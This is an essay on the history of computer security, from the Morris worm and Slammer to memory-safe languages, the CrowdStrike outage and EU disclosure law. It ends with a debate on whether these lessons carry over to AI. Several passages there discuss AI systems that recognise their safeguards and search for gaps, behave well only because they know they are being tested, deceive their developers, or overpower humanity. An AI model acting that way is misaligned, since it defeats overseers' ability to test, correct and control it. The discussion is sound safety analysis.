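DARPA, which had funded the network that became the Internet, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 14 November 1988, twelve days after the release of the Morris worm. Its coordination centre was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) argued that no single organisation could employ enough experts to deal with so many kinds of computer. CERT therefore had a core of five people and more than 100 outside specialists who had agreed to be on call. It could recommend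 action but could not order anyone to take it.

CERT expected to find funding outside the US government within three to five years. Decades later it had 250 staff and a budget of $70 million, and Communications of the ACM reported that most of the money still came from the government. One likely reason is that a warning about a software flaw helps everyone who receives it, whether or not they have paid. Companies also needed somewhere to report flaws without giving the information to a competitor.

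Morris was the first person convicted by a jury under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. GAO had doubted that the law would cover a case like his. The Act punished access "without authorization" but did not define access, and Morris had legitimate accounts on several computers on the network. His lawyers also argued that he had not intended any damage. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended damage. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

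A student like Morris could not have paid damages on this scale, which is a reason to use criminal penalties. But it is hard to tell whether those penalties deterred anyone. White and colleagues found that new viruses were still appearing slightly faster each year, at three or four a day by 1995, and most of their writers stayed anonymous or lived in other countries. After the ILOVEYOU worm spread around the world by e-mail in May 2000, prosecutors in the Philippines had to drop the case against the suspected author because no Philippine law at the time covered what he did. The country passed such a law within weeks, but it could not be applied to him retroactively.

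### What buyers of antivirus software could not judge

Computer owners paid for antivirus software. Companies bought licences for all their machines, and individuals bought a package and later paid for updates. Many bought it out of fear. The Michelangelo virus, first found in New Zealand in 1991, could erase data on any infected computer started on 6 March. In early 1992 news reports, encouraged by some people in the antivirus industry, predicted that it would strike hundreds of thousands of computers and then millions. People queued around the block for antivirus software, and some shops sold out.

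The predicted Michelangelo disaster did not happen. White and colleagues estimated that ordinary hardware failures would wipe out about as many disks that day as the virus would. But people who bought antivirus software and checked their computers found plenty of other viruses, including one called Stoned, which turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. The number of incidents fell for several months afterwards. The panic probably did some good, but only because the same software happened to detect more common viruses. Computer owners greatly overestimated the risk from Michelangelo, unlike the home owners who had ignored the small risk of electric shock for years.

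Choosing a good product was also difficult. Advertisements often gave the number of viruses that a scanner could detect, but ten viruses caused more than two-thirds of the incidents in the IBM sample, so a product that recognised a thousand more might be no safer. From 1993 the American researcher Joe Wells compiled the WildList, a list of viruses that contributors had reported finding on real computers. In 1998 the British magazine *Virus Bulletin* began giving an award to scanners that detected every virus on that list.

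These tests made the advertising easier to check, but they mainly used viruses that antivirus companies already had, so a perfect score did little to show how fast a company would respond to a new one. Buyers could not easily learn this from experience either, because a scanner that misses a virus reports nothing, just like a scanner on a clean computer. Antivirus software also had no equivalent of the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, because hardly any insurers in the 1990s stood to lose much money if a virus scanner failed.

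### How much the market achieved

Antivirus software worked well for organisations that used it properly. White and colleagues call it remarkably effective within a given organisation, and well-run companies did have few infected machines. No regulator designed the software or told companies to buy it. Antivirus companies had a strong reason to keep up with new viruses, because customers could switch to a competitor when their subscriptions came up for renewal.

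The same paper found that antivirus software had not caused the main changes in how common viruses were worldwide. This is fairly credible because IBM developed antivirus software and had a commercial reason to claim a larger effect. After 1992, incidents involving viruses that infect program files fell sharply, while those involving boot viruses kept rising. Scanners looked for both, so they cannot easily explain the difference. The researchers gave more weight to changes in computers and operating systems. The Brain virus, for example, appeared in 1987 and spread when people started their computers from diskettes. It became rare as people bought machines with hard disks, which they wanted for speed and storage.

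Neither the market nor the government foresaw the problem especially well. About three years after his 1984 paper, Cohen applied to the National Science Foundation for money to study countermeasures, but the agency told him the subject was not of current interest, according to *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003). Public money mattered more once worms could cross networks. The universities whose programmers stopped the Morris worm depended heavily on government funding, and so did CERT.

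Antivirus companies also had to rely on software makers to fix the flaws that let worms in, and those fixes were expensive. Officials at one large computer maker told GAO that a single fix could require about 12 different patches and that sending them to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. More than a month after the Morris worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws it had used.

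## Network security since 2001: safer design and the arrival of law

By 2003 software makers often had a patch ready before an attack began, but many customers had not installed it. Early on 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began to spread among computers running a Microsoft database program. The security researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw it used in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public.

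### Ten minutes in January 2003

The number of computers infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*). At that rate, one infection would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The worm slowed only when its own traffic had filled the available connections. Within ten minutes it had infected at least 75,000 computers, more than 90 percent of those that were vulnerable.

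The same researchers analyzed the worm in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003). Slammer was 376 bytes long, so it fitted into a single packet of data, which it sent to one random address after another without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to contact each computer and wait for an answer before it could send itself, and the number of computers it infected took 37 minutes to double.

Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, and emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. Many sites began to block the worm's packets within an hour, which relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every computer it could infect. Programmers had taken about a day to publish fixes for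 the Morris worm. Slammer spread too fast for any group of people to stop, so the only safe computers were those whose owners had already patched them.

Some owners had good excuses for not patching. The patch was awkward to install, and Microsoft's database component came inside other products, so people could be running it without knowing it. Microsoft itself had failed to patch some of its own computers.

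### Anderson on incentives

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had already argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that security failures came at least as much from incentives as from technology. His first example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, so the banks there grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

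Anderson thinks trouble is likely whenever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. He illustrates this externality with the economist Hal Varian's remark that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect himself, but hardly $1 to stop criminals using his machine to attack Amazon. Slammer only partly fits this argument, because an infected site usually lost its own connection as well as causing problems for its neighbours.

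Software makers had other reasons to neglect security. People want the program that everyone else uses, so the first product to become popular tends to win the whole market. A maker who delays a release to remove flaws may lose the market to a competitor. Strict security also makes work harder for the outside developers whose applications attract customers. Anderson therefore thought it perfectly rational for a company to ship a flawed first version and fix the flaws by the third.

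Buyers also could not easily reward a company that did better. Anderson borrows an example about used cars from the economist George Akerlof. Half the cars on a market are good ones worth $3,000, half are bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers can tell which is which. Buyers offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000. Independent testing could solve the problem, but under the main international scheme for evaluating security products, the maker chose and paid the tester. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found none of the results satisfactory. Underwriters Laboratories had begun with a better arrangement, in which the insurers who relied on its tests paid for them.

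### Safer settings and automatic updates

In January 2002, a year before Slammer, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its developers and search the existing code for flaws.

The most useful changes for ordinary computer owners came in August 2004, in a free update to Windows XP. Microsoft used it to turn on the firewall, a program that blocks incoming connections the computer did not initiate, and to press owners to accept automatic patches. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but Microsoft had left it off. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected huge numbers of home computers, most of which the firewall would have protected.

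A default setting works because people rarely change it. Few home owners had added ground-fault interrupters to old houses, but the new firewall protected users unless they turned it off. Automatic updates work only if someone still makes them and the owner lets them run. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months before.

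### The browser sandbox

A firewall does little against a harmful web page, because the user requested the page. A browser processes text, pictures and programs from strangers, and before 2008 a flaw in any part of the browser usually gave an attacker the same access as the user.

Google's Chrome browser, released in September 2008, put its riskiest work, reading and drawing web pages, in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. This work runs in a separate program that cannot open the user's files directly. It has to send requests to a more trusted part of the browser, which allows only certain ones. An attacker who takes over the separate program therefore needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox.

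In 2001 Anderson had mentioned a related remedy, which was to make the critical part of a system small enough that designers could find nearly all its flaws. He doubted this would happen soon, because it would inconvenience application developers. Chrome largely avoided that obstacle, since web authors did not have to change their pages.

Sandboxes slow software down. When Google's engineers rewrote one small Chrome component in a safer language, they could take it out of its sandbox, and it ran 20 times faster, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). A sandbox also cannot protect a user who types his password into a fake bank's website. Developers of AI agents have since adopted sandboxes to limit what an agent can reach.

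### Memory errors

Slammer infected computers through a buffer overflow, as the Morris worm had done on some machines fifteen years earlier. A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. The older languages C and C++ don't automatically check that the data fit. If a program reserves 16 bytes and copies in 100, the other 84 overwrite whatever is next in memory. That may include the address of the instruction the program should run next, and an attacker who replaces that address can make the computer run their own code.

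Google divides the industry's response into four generations. Companies first patched each flaw after somebody found it. Then they added defences that made flaws harder to exploit, but these slowed programs down, and attackers kept finding ways around them. Next, companies automated testing, for example by feeding a program millions of odd inputs to make it crash. The fourth generation is memory-safe languages, such as Rust, which prevent nearly all such errors. Rust checks that data fit in the memory set aside for them, and its compiler rejects most code that could use memory after giving it up.

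Replacing all the old code would be enormously expensive. Google argues that it is also unnecessary, because flaws disappear from old code as people find and fix them. If the average flaw survives for *L* years, the share still present after *t* years is

e^(−t/L)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, about 14 percent of those in a batch of code remain after five years. A wider study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which would leave a little under a third after the same period. Either way, most flaws are in recent code, so a company that writes new code in a safe language and leaves the old code alone should see its memory errors fall quickly.

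Android, Google's operating system for phones, has followed this pattern. Memory errors made up 76 percent of its known flaws in 2019, when its developers began to favour safe languages for new code, and 24 percent in 2024. In 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time, according to *Rust in Android*, a report by a Google engineer (Vander Stoep, 2025).

A falling share could just mean that people were finding more flaws of other kinds, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory errors in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Google's own figure for 2024 was 36, projected from the 27 found by September. Dividing 223 and 36 by the shares for those years gives about 290 flaws in total in 2019 and 150 in 2024. On these rough figures, memory errors fell by more than 80 percent and total flaws by about half, even though other flaws rose from about 70 to 114. Google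 also considers memory errors more dangerous than most other flaws.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Engineers had found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's C and C++ code. A single flaw is a very small sample, and the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its mistakes. But luck cannot explain a gap this wide, because even if the expected number of flaws were five or six, the rate would be only about 1 per million lines.

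Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after somebody finds it, which is one weakness in Google's argument about old code. The worst flaw in Android's November 2026 update was a buffer overflow in C++ code that makes preview images, and an attacker could exploit it without the phone's owner doing anything. The file has a 2017 copyright notice, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), but nobody has said when the mistake was made.

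### Why some companies paid for security

Microsoft and Google spent heavily on security although no law required it. This is consistent with Anderson's argument, which concerns who bears the cost of poor security, because both companies had begun to bear more of it. By 2002 Windows already dominated its market, so Microsoft risked little by slowing down, and worms were embarrassing it in front of large customers. In September 2001 the research firm Gartner had advised companies hit by recent worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Microsoft's turn to security after winning its market is close to the pattern Anderson described, of shipping first and fixing later.

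Google says it moved Android to safer languages because memory errors were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. The company wrote much of the code and had to organise the repairs, so it gained directly from needing fewer. Rust also saved time. Vander Stoep found that engineers withdrew medium and large changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and that reviewing them took 25 percent less time. He compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers, but teams may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work. A safety measure that makes a product cheaper needs no law to spread, just as Mississippi steamboat owners bought better feed pumps without being required to.

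Phone makers have weaker incentives. Google writes the Android patches, but each manufacturer has to adapt them and send them to phones it sold years ago, and earns little by doing so. Cybernews reports that 43.6 percent of active Android devices run versions too old to receive new patches. If Android has nearly 4 billion users, as some estimates suggest, that could mean well over a billion devices whose owners won't benefit from Google's better code until they buy another phone.

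### The CrowdStrike failure

Automatic updates remove the delay that let Slammer spread, but they also let a mistake reach every customer at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers but more than a hundred times as many as Slammer had infected.

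Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, so that it can monitor everything else and attackers cannot easily switch it off. The new file made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list where the program had supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list, and because it was in the kernel, the error crashed the whole operating system. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and somebody had to go to each one and delete the file.

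This was a memory error. Rust would have stopped the program from reading the wrong memory, but the driver might still have halted unless its programmers had planned for the mistake. A gradual release would have been safer. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but not these smaller files, which went to everyone at once. The company has since begun to release them in stages.

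A fuse that fails by cutting the power darkens only one circuit, but Falcon's failure shut down computers at hospitals and airlines on the same morning because so many organisations had bought the same good product. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the failure cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10 to 20 percent of that. CrowdStrike's revenue in the previous financial year was about $3.1 billion, and its contracts limit what it owes customers. Delta Air Lines, which put its own loss at $500 million, sued anyway, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead.

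### Laws on disclosure

The first widespread security laws required companies to disclose data breaches. From July 2003 California made organisations tell residents when an intruder had probably obtained their unencrypted personal data, and by 2018 every American state had a similar law. These laws dealt with part of Anderson's problem, since customers could now learn which companies had lost their data. The laws also gave companies a reason to encrypt personal data, because companies did not have to announce the theft of encrypted data.

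Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2011 that breach-notification laws had modestly reduced identity theft caused by data breaches, by about 6 percent. The researchers could compare states with and without a law because the states adopted them at different times. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for arc-fault interrupters. Customers who receive a notice can watch their bank accounts, but they cannot get the data back or repair the software.

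Disclosing flaws in products remained largely voluntary for longer (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act changes this for nearly every product with a data connection, from baby monitors to operating systems. It became law in December 2024 and takes effect in stages.

| From | What manufacturers must do | Which products |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | All, including those already on the market |
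| 11 December 2027 | Design products securely, choose safe default settings and supply security updates | New ones, and older ones that change substantially |

The first stage began on time. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and a fuller account within 72 hours. A final report is due no more than 14 days after a fix or another remedy becomes available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The manufacturer must also tell affected users. The reports go through a single website, which passes them to national response teams much like the one DARPA set up after the Morris worm. The website's first version cannot accept reports automatically, so somebody must type each one into a form, as Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting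 Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) explains.

The reporting duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). But the duty to repair flaws ends with the support period, and manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems. A company may therefore have to report an attack on an old device it no longer has to fix.

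In the second stage, manufacturers will normally have to supply security updates for at least five years, and national authorities will be able to fine them up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not require a particular programming language or type of sandbox. Companies that already follow good practice may have to change little besides their paperwork. The law will probably matter most for makers of cheap devices, who earn nothing more from a device once it is sold and whose customers cannot judge its security. Nobody can yet measure the law's effect on attacks, because its main duties do not take effect for more than a year.

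### AI and the search for flaws

Anderson's 2001 paper also includes a calculation showing why defenders are at a disadvantage when they have to find every bug and an attacker needs only one that they missed. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year then finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1 percent. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but his assumptions imply the lower figures used here, which strengthen his point.

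AI systems can read code far faster than people can, so attackers and defenders can both test software with less effort. Anderson's model leads to a surprising conclusion about which side benefits.

| Testing by each side | Bugs the attacker finds in a year | Of those, bugs the defender has missed |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2001 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 0.05 |

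A hundredfold increase helps the attacker, because he finds many more bugs while the defender still misses over a third of them. With a thousandfold increase, the defender finds nearly all the bugs and leaves the attacker almost none to use. The model assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, and that the defender goes first, repairs hundreds of thousands of bugs and gets every customer to install the repairs. The last assumption did not hold for Slammer, which spread because many customers had not installed an available repair.

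Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made finding flaws much easier. In March the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity. Opus 4.6 was less successful at writing attacks, producing only two that worked in several hundred attempts, and only on a test version without the browser's sandbox. A month later Anthropic said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced working attacks 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. These are Anthropic's claims about its own products, but Mozilla confirmed and repaired the Firefox flaws.

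Volunteers who maintain free software have fared less well. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program built into billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026 after receiving a flood of worthless reports written with AI. Anderson had joked in 2001 that if a defender found enough bugs, Microsoft would start ignoring his messages.

Patches can also help attackers. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw being repaired, then attack computers that have not installed the patch. Google publishes the source code of Android's patches within 48 hours of announcing them, and Cybernews warns that AI can speed up the comparison. Slammer appeared six months after Microsoft's patch. An owner who waits that long today takes a much greater risk, and the owner of an unsupported phone can only replace it.

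Counts of patched flaws are a poor measure of AI's effect. Android's November 2026 update repaired 216 flaws, compared with 25 in October, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜's *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026). AI tools may have found some of them, but a monthly total also depends on when Google and its suppliers finish their repairs. Many of the 216 are in components from particular chip makers and do not affect every phone, according to Clubic's *Android : Google corrige 216 failles de sécurité, dont 23 vulnérabilités critiques* (2026). Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act will not show AI's full effect either. The Act does not require manufacturers to report a flaw just because it exists if nobody has yet used it in an attack, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026), and most of the flaws that AI finds for defenders would fall into this group.

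### Fewer flaws and larger losses

Phones and browsers are now much harder to break into than computers were in 2003. Attackers usually need several flaws where one used to be enough, and worms that infect most of the vulnerable machines within minutes have become rare. The losses Americans reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center nevertheless grew from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025.

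These totals do not measure the quality of software. People do more of their business online than in 2019, and more victims may know where to complain. Fraud made up about 83 percent of the losses in 2024. In a typical case, a criminal persuades somebody to invest in a fake scheme or pay an invoice into the wrong account. The victim's phone and browser work as designed, so a safer programming language could not have prevented the loss.

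The FBI's figures also leave out much of the harm from attacks on companies. Victims reported only about $12 million in losses in 2024 from ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays. That figure excludes lost business, and many companies never tell the FBI what they lost. In February 2024 criminals used ransomware against Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, and pharmacies and hospitals went unpaid for weeks. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, put the attack's cost for the year at about $3 billion. The criminals got in with a stolen password, through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. Such checks had been widely available for years, and UnitedHealth's own policy required them.

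## The dispute over whether these histories apply to AI, up to 2025

Engineers learned to make boilers, wiring and computers safer mainly by studying what had gone wrong with them, even where it took a law to get people to use the remedies. People who expect AI to become safe in the same way assume that it too will fail in ways we can survive and learn from. Their critics think we might not survive the first really serious failure.

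### Crawford and the history of fire

Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, bases his view of AI on the history of city fires, which used to destroy whole districts. Many separate improvements ended such fires. Steam pumps and hydrants delivered more water. Telegraphs, and later smoke detectors, gave firefighters an earlier warning, which matters because a fire grows exponentially. Brick and concrete buildings left less to burn. After deadly fires in crowded buildings, such as the Iroquois Theatre in 1903, people learned to keep exit doors unlocked and make them open outwards.

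Crawford expects AI to become safe gradually too, through many layers of protection. These layers include law, such as building codes, as well as engineering. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he accepts that older technologies became safe only after people died. Many technicians who used early X-ray machines, which had no shielding, lost their hands. He thinks it is rational to test new products more thoroughly today, before anyone gets hurt. But he fears that an agency demanding proof of safety before approving any AI system could stall progress for decades, as happened with nuclear power. He prefers the American approach to self-driving cars, where companies kept developing the technology and put it on the road cautiously.

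Crawford also criticises people in AI safety who dismiss any safeguard that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable. He wants every safeguard that adds some protection, though he concedes that half-measures can create false confidence and that some disasters may be too big to learn from. In The Roots of Progress' *What happened to the idea of progress?*, he names AI as a technology that may threaten the human race.

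The protection added by several layers of safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Three safeguards that each miss one danger in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their failures are unrelated. If the same cause defeats all three, they will miss one in ten, the same as a single safeguard. Unlike a fire, an AI system that could recognise its safeguards and was trying to get round them would search for gaps, much as virus writers did when they tested their work against commercial scanners.

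### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool and that people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity normal, and think AI may change the world as much as electricity did.

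Their main argument is that new technology spreads slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for American productivity, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around production lines before the motors were much use. AI seems to have spread faster. One study found that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024. It also found that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, though figures from 2024 are a poor guide to later years.

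Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm. They had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods can hide serious mistakes. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what a doctor had already noticed. Slow adoption limits how many people such a mistake can hurt, but hospitals still adopted this tool.

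Narayanan and Kapoor think that market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents and that regulation should fill the gaps. They list steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation as industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. This account is too simple for steamboats, because the risk of an explosion per mile was already falling before the 1852 act.

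Self-driving cars are a better example of markets and law working together. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, outlasted two less careful competitors, Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to this outcome. But Cruise failed in large part because it lost its licence, so customers were not the only cause. Markets and law worked less well for social media. It is very hard to prove that a company's feed caused a particular harm, so companies had little reason to make their feeds safer, and regulators were slow to act.

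Narayanan and Kapoor's general policy is resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from accidents that nobody can predict. For example, governments could require companies to report accidents, and protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building powerful AI, because if everyone depends on a few models, one flaw can affect everyone, as happened when worms attacked Windows. They would rather have many models, including ones that anybody can download. They admit that having many models could make it harder to control a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, so this part of their policy would make things worse if they are wrong about how capable AI will become.

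Slow adoption also gives less protection when the dangerous system is still inside the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from deployment, not development. But a developer can give a new model access to tools and the internet long before a hospital buys it, and several of the 2026 accidents happened during developers' own tests.

### Huang's comparison with cybersecurity

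In late 2025 Jensen Huang suggested a different model on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*. He said cybersecurity works because companies tell one another when they detect an attack, and they all share the patches. Huang expects AI developers to do the same and their systems to watch one another. "My AI is going to take care of me," he told Rogan, according to Security Business' *What Cybersecurity Teaches Us About Surviving AI* (2026).

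People did cooperate in this way in response to the Morris worm. But such cooperation has needed public money to fund CERT and, more recently, a European law that requires manufacturers to report some flaws. Sharing a patch also does not get people to install it, as the Slammer worm showed.

Huang's idea that one AI system can protect people from another works only if the protector is about as capable as the attacker and fails in different ways. Leveson's example of separately written programs that make the same mistake is a reason to doubt the second condition, since AI systems that learn from much of the same text could easily share weaknesses too.

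In December 2025 Huang said that separate state laws would bring the industry to a halt but that "a federal AI regulation is the wisest", according to the news site Newsio. He also opposed a bill that would have made American chipmakers serve customers at home before exporting advanced chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* points out how much the bill would have hurt Nvidia. A single federal law suits a company that sells everywhere, much as a single wiring code suited the makers of switches. Huang's position had hardened by September 2026, when he said that no new laws were needed.

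### The argument that there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known critic of relying on trial and error. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that scientists could make advanced AI safe if they had a hundred years and could retry as often as they liked, but that they will have to succeed on the "first critical try".

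Yudkowsky argues that somebody will eventually build an AI system capable of overpowering humanity, and that its developers will have tested their safety methods only on weaker systems, in situations where failure was not fatal. The powerful system will inevitably meet problems unlike those in its training, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On AGI Ruin* includes the further premise that such a system will arrive more or less on schedule whether or not it is safe.

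Yudkowsky points out that for decades most researchers built neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, with a mathematical function called a sigmoid, until they found that a simpler one worked better. He thinks alignment may have equally simple solutions, but that the first critical try will come before anyone has found them.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it has left. They want governments to agree to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI.

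Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, asks what Yudkowsky's phrase means and whether the claim is true. If a critical try is one on which failure kills everybody, nobody can learn from failing it. It is much less clear how much people can learn beforehand from non-critical failures. Engineers cannot repair a lost space probe, but they have lost many and built better ones afterwards.

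Narayanan and Kapoor think people would learn a great deal about an AI system before giving it important work. If a company told a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, the company would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so they would never give it to a machine that takes orders too literally.

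This argument is convincing for a system that is merely clumsy, but not for one that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. The pressure test for a steamboat's boiler was harsher than ordinary use, whereas the trials that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are easier than the work that follows, because a system with little power has little to gain by misbehaving. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it lying. Yudkowsky's objection is that engineers may not solve the problem in time.

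Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it may be zero and that research could show this. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. That risk was speculative in the same sense, and astronomers were still right to keep watching the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI risks too, but they object to restricting people's freedom because of probabilities that have no solid basis.

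### Safeguards that postpone a failure

In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safeguards could do more harm than good. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would not prevent the fall, but it would help her climb higher first, so giving it to her would be irresponsible.

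They apply the same reasoning to AI. If a serious failure is certain, and will do more harm the more powerful AI is when it happens, then safeguards that delay the first failure until AI is more powerful can be expected to make the outcome worse. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the certainty of failure. Say that without a safeguard, an early accident kills 10,000 people and shocks everybody into giving up powerful AI. With the safeguard, the early accident never happens. The safeguard then either works for good, with probability *s*, or fails later and lets an accident kill 1 million people. The expected number of deaths with the safeguard is

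(1 − s) × 1,000,000

which is below 10,000 only if *s* is more than 99 percent. If the later accident would kill only 20,000, the safeguard is worth having as long as *s* is more than 50 percent. The argument is therefore strongest when AI quickly becomes much more dangerous.

What people do after the early accident also matters. If they carry on as before, they suffer both accidents without the safeguard and at most the later one with it. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and we can protect only the village. Protecting the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but is obviously right. They doubt AI is like this, because nobody can be sure the final catastrophe will happen anyway. They add that safeguards might bring the catastrophe closer by making AI seem safe and attracting investment.

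They also answer several other replies.

| Reply | Why safeguards might still help | Answer from Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Safety may improve faster than the danger grows | Safeguards rely on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety is extremely hard to achieve |
| Mitigation | We can limit the harm when AI fails | Undoing harm is harder than causing it, and the dead stay dead |
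| Learning | A serious first failure may teach us how to prevent later ones | If safeguards make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too |

The answer on learning is the weakest. It treats every climb as a fresh start, whereas somebody who has already fallen may climb differently.

Cappelen and colleagues do not object to every safeguard. They point out that locking a front door does not help create more dangerous burglars. They also accept that fixing handles to the rock might be worthwhile, because the climber can grab one as she falls. A sandbox is more like a handle, since it can limit the damage when an AI system misbehaves. A training method is closer to chalk if it only makes a system seem trustworthy enough for more important work.

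The steamboat record is mixed. Travel became much safer per mile as boilers improved, but the worst explosion, on the *Sultana*, came after most of that improvement. The worry also has some theoretical support. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a 2022 model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

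### The price of learning from accidents

Much of this dispute comes down to two numbers. One is how many accidents it takes to find a remedy. The other is the chance that any one of them is irrecoverable, meaning so destructive that society cannot repair the damage and apply the lesson. If finding the remedy takes *N* accidents and each has the same chance *p* of being irrecoverable, the chance of at least one such disaster is

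1 − (1 − p)^N

If finding the remedy takes 20 accidents and each has a 1 percent chance of being irrecoverable, the chance of at least one irrecoverable disaster is about 18 percent. That falls to about 0.2 percent if the chance per accident is 0.01 percent.

| Accidents before the remedy | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
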